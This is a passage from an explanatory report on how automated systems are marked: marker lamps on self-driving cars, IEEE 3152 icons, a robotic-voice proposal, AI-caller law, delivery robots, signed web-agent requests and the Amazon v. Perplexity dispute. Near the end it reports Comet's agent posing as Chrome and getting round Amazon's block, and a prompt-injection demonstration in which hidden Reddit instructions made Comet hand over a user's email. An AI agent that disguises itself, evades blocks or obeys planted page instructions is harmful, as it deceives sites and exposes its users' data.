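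Surveys in Britain and China found that most people want to be able to tell when a car is driving itself. In Britain, Jack Stilgoe's team at University College London surveyed about 4,800 people, and 87% agreed that it must be clear to others when a vehicle is driving itself, compared with 44% of the experts the team asked. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China surveyed 4,865 people in 26 provinces for the UN task force's November meeting. In that survey, 83.6% supported marker lamps, but only 26.1% would accept a higher price for the car.

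Among the Chinese respondents, 72.3% of pedestrians said they would hesitate on meeting an automated vehicle, 78.1% of cyclists said they would slow down, and 64.0% of drivers said they would change lanes to keep away. These answers suggest caution rather than bullying, but most respondents had never encountered a Level 3 car, and few drivers will admit in a questionnaire that they would cut in on one.

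The evidence suggests that marking a car changes little at first. Millard-Ball predicted that people would exploit automated cars, but this would happen only after they had learned that the cars always give way, and no experiment has run long enough to observe it. The driverless taxis in American cities are the nearest thing to a long trial.

### Police officers, pedestrians and driverless taxis

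The lamp shows a traffic officer whether a person watching a film at the wheel of a Level 3 car is committing an offence. Mercedes-Benz gives this as one of the lamp's main uses, and Japan's proposal lists enforcement among its reasons, along with social acceptance and the smooth passage of emergency vehicles. Someone directing traffic by hand around a crash would also want to know whether an approaching car has a driver who will understand hand signals.

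A police officer has time to look again, can be trained, and can stop the car if the lamp doesn't match the behaviour inside the car. If China's draft traffic law passes, the lamp will also give a first hint of whether to pursue the driver or the manufacturer, but it won't be conclusive, because a lamp can fail and leaves no record of whether it was on. China already requires automated cars to record when the system is on, and that record would be better evidence in a dispute.

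Pedestrians have less use for the lamp, because a steady turquoise light can't show whether the car has detected them. It might still spare them from trying to make eye contact with a driver who is reading. But Drive Pilot works on motorways, where there are no pedestrians. The case for 360° visibility will become stronger if Level 3 systems move into towns.

Showing pedestrians what the car will do next would help them more, but would also be riskier. A Korean government project that ran from 2021 to 2026 had cars project messages onto the road or show them on a display. GlobalAutoRegs reports that projected messages cut pedestrians' decision time by 3.64 seconds, and that every participant chose to cross when shown a message that the car was yielding. That trust is dangerous if the message is wrong. Kai Holländer and colleagues (2019) studied this risk in virtual reality with 18 people,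 some of whom met cars with faulty displays. Those people's trust fell sharply after an error but soon recovered.

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, does not fit its cars with a turquoise lamp. Waymo's own researchers estimated that, over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, the cars were involved in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have been over the same distance. An automated car can evidently be safe for pedestrians without a marker lamp.

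People can recognize a Waymo without a lamp by the spinning sensors on its roof and, often, its empty front seats, so the lack of a lamp doesn't show that recognition is unimportant. BSI's *Road vehicles ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* assumes that the design of purpose-built driverless vehicles will make them obvious, and for now that is also true of converted cars with bulky sensors. The taxis don't need a lamp that switches on and off, because their appearance marks them all the time and they never hand over the driving to a passenger.

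The way people treat driverless cars gives some support to both sides. Activists in San Francisco found in 2023 that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilize a driverless taxi, and crowds have set several on fire. In 2024 two men stood in front of one to pester the woman inside, knowing that it would not drive at them. These incidents support the carmakers' worry about targeting. But pedestrians have not brought traffic to a standstill by walking out at will, although a simple reading of the game of chicken suggests they would. Waymo found its cars too cautious for busy streets, and by 2025 it had made them what one of its managers called "confidently assertive". A car that does not always yield gives pedestrians a reason to wait, whether or not it has a lamp.

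Police officers haven't needed a lamp to recognize the taxis either. When officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could see that it had no driver, but they couldn't write a ticket without one. Since July 2026, a state law has let them send a notice to the company instead.

The lamp is therefore mainly useful on private cars that look like any other and switch between human and automated driving during a journey, such as a Mercedes saloon with Drive Pilot. A carmaker could also use those cars to gather the missing evidence. It could fit lamps to a few thousand of them, switch the lamps on for a random half of the automated journeys, and use the cars' cameras to check whether other drivers cut in more often when the lamps are on. The trial would have to last several years and take place where people had been taught what turquoise means.

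## Marks for AI voices, robots and web agents, 2024 to 2026

People have to learn separately what a marker lamp, an icon on a picture and a notice in a chat window mean. The engineering association IEEE has tried to define one set of marks for all of these. Its standard, IEEE 3152, is meant to show who or what is behind "online, telephone, robotic, or other electronic interactions" (IEEE, 2024). IEEE's board approved the standard in December 2024, and the 40-page text appeared in May 2025.

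### Five categories for every channel

Nell Watson, who chairs the group that wrote the standard, lists its categories. According to Watson (2025), in *IEEE 3152*, people should be able to tell whether they are dealing with

1. a real person,
2. an autonomous AI system,
3. a mixture of the two that operates under human oversight,
4. a person whose actions an AI is steering, or
5. media that AI has significantly altered.

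The marks take three forms: an icon shown on a screen or a robot's body at the start of an interaction, an equivalent spoken notice on the telephone, and metadata tags that let software detect the category. The tags can be embedded in existing formats such as Content Credentials. The standard covers who or what is in control, but not how an AI system reaches its decisions.

Five categories are a lot for an untrained public, and the third and fourth are hard to tell apart. A call-centre worker who reads out replies written by software might belong in either. The European Commission's guidelines treat such a worker as a person, provided that the worker really reviews each reply. A swindler might also want to put the mark for real people on a bot. Watson expects later versions to work with cryptographic watermarks, but the icon or spoken sentence itself would still be easy to copy.

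There is little sign that anyone uses the marks. Watson wrote in August 2025 that a growing number of AI organizations and media outlets were trying them out, but named none. China had already set its own wording by then, and the EU published its own icon in 2026. The EU's icon is free, but companies have to buy the text of IEEE 3152 to follow it.

### A robotic voice on purpose

A spoken notice works only for people who hear it, and someone who joins a call late or receives a short clip may not. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed marking the voice itself. Every talking AI would pass its speech through a ring modulator, an effect that multiplies the sound by a steady low tone. They suggested a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz for the tone and a strength of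 at least 20% for the effect.

Multiplying two tones produces their sum and their difference. For a 200 Hz tone and a 30 Hz modulator,

sin(2π·200t) × sin(2π·30t) = ½[cos(2π·170t) − cos(2π·230t)]

A voice at a pitch of 200 Hz also contains tones at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on, and the modulator splits each of them in the same way.

| Tone in the voice | Tones after modulation by 30 Hz |
|---|---|
| 200 Hz | 170 and 230 Hz |
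| 400 Hz | 370 and 430 Hz |
| 600 Hz | 570 and 630 Hz |

The new tones are not multiples of 200 Hz, and listeners hear the mismatch as a metallic roughness. If 20% means that the modulated sound is added to the original at a fifth of its strength, each new tone is 20 dB weaker than the one it came from, so the words should remain clear. The effect is also audible over an ordinary telephone line, which cuts off sounds below about 300 Hz, because the higher tones in the voice are split too.

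Schneier and Raghavan think people would quickly understand the signal because they have heard this sound for decades. The BBC made the voices of the Daleks, the robotic villains of *Doctor Who*, by running an actor's speech through a ring modulator at about 30 Hz. The proposal relies on an association people already have, as the engine-like sounds of electric cars do. It also works in any language and in a one-second clip.

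Several readers who listened to the samples on Schneier's blog heard a bad connection or an over-compressed recording rather than a robot. If that reaction is common, listeners will mistake some human calls on poor phone lines for AI calls. In an invented set of 1,000 calls, AI makes 100, all of them modulated, and 45 of the 900 human calls (5%) are distorted in a way that sounds similar. Only 100 of the 145 calls with the effect, or 69%, then come from an AI.

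Other readers found the sound grating or painful through headphones, and one with slightly impaired hearing could barely follow the strongest sample. Only a handful of volunteers commented, but their reactions help identify who should test the mark first. Blind people may listen to synthetic speech for hours a day. Some people who have lost their speech use a synthetic copy of their own voice, and a rule requiring the mark on all artificial voices would make them sound like machines.

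The proposal acknowledges that criminals will ignore the standard, but predicts that most AI speech will come from large companies that could adopt it. One reader compared the idea to the "evil bit", a 2003 April Fools' joke proposing that attackers label their own malicious data. The mark would also be easy to remove. If the effect multiplies the voice by 1 + 0.2 sin(2π·30t), software that works out the timing can divide by the same quantity to recover the clean voice. Honest companies also have a reason to leave the modulator out if they lose sales when their callers sound artificial, as in the earlier example of the two companies with AI callers. The standard would therefore probably need to be required by law, and even then a clean voice would not prove that the caller is human.

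### American rules on AI callers

American telephone law restricts when an AI may call but sets no rule for how it should sound. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991.

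Callers therefore need a person's consent before they use an AI voice, and written consent if they are selling something. There are a few exceptions, such as emergencies. The message must begin by identifying the business or person responsible for it. People who receive an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million.

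These rules require callers to disclose who is responsible for the call, but not that the voice is artificial. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose that too at the start of each call, with an exemption for people who use an artificial voice because of a disability. The existing rules also don't cover bots that answer when a person calls a company, though some state chatbot laws do. The FCC's reading of the Act is also less secure now, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow it.

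### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots have more settled rules than AI voices, probably because cities can refuse to let them in. Washington State and Texas both passed laws in 2019 that require a delivery robot to carry a marker with a company's name, its contact details and a unique number. At night the robot needs front and rear lights visible from 500 feet (about 150 metres). San Francisco's 2017 rules for test robots also required headlights, a warning sound and a person within 30 feet. Since April 2023, operators in Japan have had to notify the prefectural authorities and display the number they receive. The robot must also have an emergency stop button that stands out from its surroundings.

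Many of the knee-high robots made by the company Starship carry a small flag on a pole, which helps drivers see them over a parked car. The flag and the robots' lights are presence signals. When a robot blocks a wheelchair ramp, people usually want to know whose it is. They can read the phone number on the robot without an app, unlike a drone's Remote ID, and call the company directly.

None of these markings shows whether software or a remote employee is steering. That matters little for a slow sidewalk robot, which has to give way to pedestrians anyway, but more for humanoid robots, which may work in homes. In 2025, for example, the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot that its remote staff can control for chores the robot hasn't learned. A person in the room may care a good deal whether someone is watching through the robot's cameras.

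Humanoid robots have no widely shared mark to show that they are autonomous. IEEE 3152 offers icons for a robot's body and a category for mixed control, and the EU's disclosure duty covers robots that converse with people. A plate with the maker's name and serial number helps investigators but is too small to read from across a room. For now, most humanoids are easy to recognize as machines by their visible joints and blank visors, but makers could cover these.

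### How a web agent can declare itself

A shop's website detects visitors only through the requests that reach its server. Each request includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the visitor's browser. An agent could identify itself by adding a word such as "bot" to this string, as many search crawlers do.

But the string no longer reliably identifies the software that sends it. Some websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognize, so browser makers copy the names of established ones. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that Chrome's string includes "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari". The string is also trivial to fake, so a dishonest crawler can pose as a respected one. Sites sometimes check the sender's network address as well, but agents often run on computers rented from cloud companies, whose addresses pass from one customer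 to the next.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on a stronger method called Web Bot Auth. Its September 2026 draft, by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, is Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. It works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates two matching cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
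2. With each request, the agent sends three extra lines, called headers. One gives that address, one lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and one contains the signature itself.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. The site decides whether to serve the agent, slow it down or refuse it. If a request has no signature, the site can ask for one.

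The declaration is separate from the user-agent string, so an agent built on Chrome's software can keep the Chrome string, receive pages that display properly, and still identify itself. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests with an early version of this method since 2025.

A valid signature proves only that the sender holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized its actions. A provider with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. A signature that covers only the site's name can also be copied and reused for any page on that site until it expires, so the draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Because signing is optional, a request without a signature may come from a person, an old crawler or an agent whose operator doesn't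 want it noticed.

Other proposals would add the missing information. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (May 2026) describes a file in which an agent's provider states its identity, its purpose and how often it expects to send requests. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, so that people harmed by one copy could trace it. Tobin South and colleagues suggested in 2025 that an agent also carry a signed statement of who delegated its task and what it is allowed to do. A shop could then check, for example, that a customer had authorized an agent to spend up to $50. A file that a provider writes about itself is much weaker evidence unless somebody checks the name in it.

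#### Pages and social media accounts

A draft submitted to the IETF in April 2025 proposed an AI-Disclosure header, which a server would send with a web page. It distinguishes pages made without AI, pages that AI modified, pages that AI wrote and a person reviewed, and pages generated with little or no human involvement. The header applies to the whole page, so it can't separate a journalist's article from the AI summary above it. Readers would see the information only if their browser displayed it. Companies that collect training data might be the most interested in using the header, because they want to avoid text written by other models.

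Social platforms label bots in two ways. On X, the owner of an automated account can add an "Automated" label that names the human-run account behind it. This tells people who is responsible, but an owner who wants to deceive them will leave it off. Discord and Telegram make official bots connect through a separate technical route, which lets the platforms identify them. Discord adds a tag to these bots, and Telegram normally requires their usernames to end in "bot". Most bots that use the official route are labelled, but someone can still break the platform's rules by using software to run an ordinary account.

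### Amazon against Perplexity

A sharp dispute over whether an agent must identify itself concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can find and buy products on Amazon at a user's request. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site. Even if Comet had identified itself, those terms would still have barred it from logging in to a customer's account.

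According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Amazon noticed Perplexity's web agent Comet in August 2025 and found that it presented itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify the agent. Amazon then blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. In November, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

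In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order within days and overturned it on 4 August. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and the judges held that this person was the user because of how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's theory could make customers criminals for using such a browser.

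The court did not decide whether a shopping agent has to identify itself. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the ruling might not protect an agent that contacts a shop from its provider's own servers, and that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

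Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September the company filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse, which Amazon says also fails to identify itself, after Meta declined a request to remove the store from Muse. The EU's disclosure duty would not settle such cases, because it protects people who deal with an AI, not a shop's servers.

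### Why an agent might stay undeclared

Amazon has good reasons to want to know when software is shopping. An agent can follow instructions hidden in a web page as if they came from its user, which is called prompt injection. The browser company Brave showed that a Reddit page with hidden instructions could make Comet hand over a user's email. If a shop knew that an agent was placing an unusual order, it could ask the customer to confirm it. Kaba also argues in the letter that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option, which harms customers and their relationship with Amazon.

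Amazon also has a commercial motive. Sellers pay it to place sponsored products high in the search results, and an agent can ignore those placements. Educated Guesswork argues that people who install Comet have chosen its experience over Amazon's, and that a browser should serve its user, as it does when it blocks advertisements or translates a page. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which supports Perplexity, objects to giving companies a veto over how the public uses information on their websites.

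Whatever a shop's motive, blocking declared agents gives other agents a reason to hide. If shops refuse 40% of orders from declared agents, and catch and refuse 10% of those from undeclared agents, then out of 1,000 attempted orders a declared agent completes 600 and an undeclared one 900. An agent completes more orders by declaring itself only if shops refuse declared agents less often than they catch undeclared ones. Signatures can help because they let a shop admit agents from a provider it trusts without also admitting impostors, but they don't help it catch agents that don't sign. Stricter checks on all unsigned visitors would catch more of these agents, but would also annoy human customers with puzzles and false accusations.

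Users have reasons to keep an agent undeclared. A shop that knows a customer is using an agent might show higher prices, or guess that the customer is disabled and relies on it. Researchers who test whether a shop treats some customers worse would learn little if their software announced itself. Signed requests could also make people easier to track. A key that a provider uses to sign for millions of customers reveals almost nothing about any of them, but if each customer's agent has its own key, shops could compare records and follow that customer from site to site. The Web Bot Auth draft does not cover anonymous authentication.

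These objections apply most strongly to identifiers that name the user. A provider could instead sign with a shared key and keep its customers' names private unless a court ordered their release, much as drone registers separate the number from the name. A shop would then know which company to complain to, but it could still turn away everyone who uses that company's agent. Perplexity would gain little from declaring Comet this way unless Amazon also agreed to let it in.
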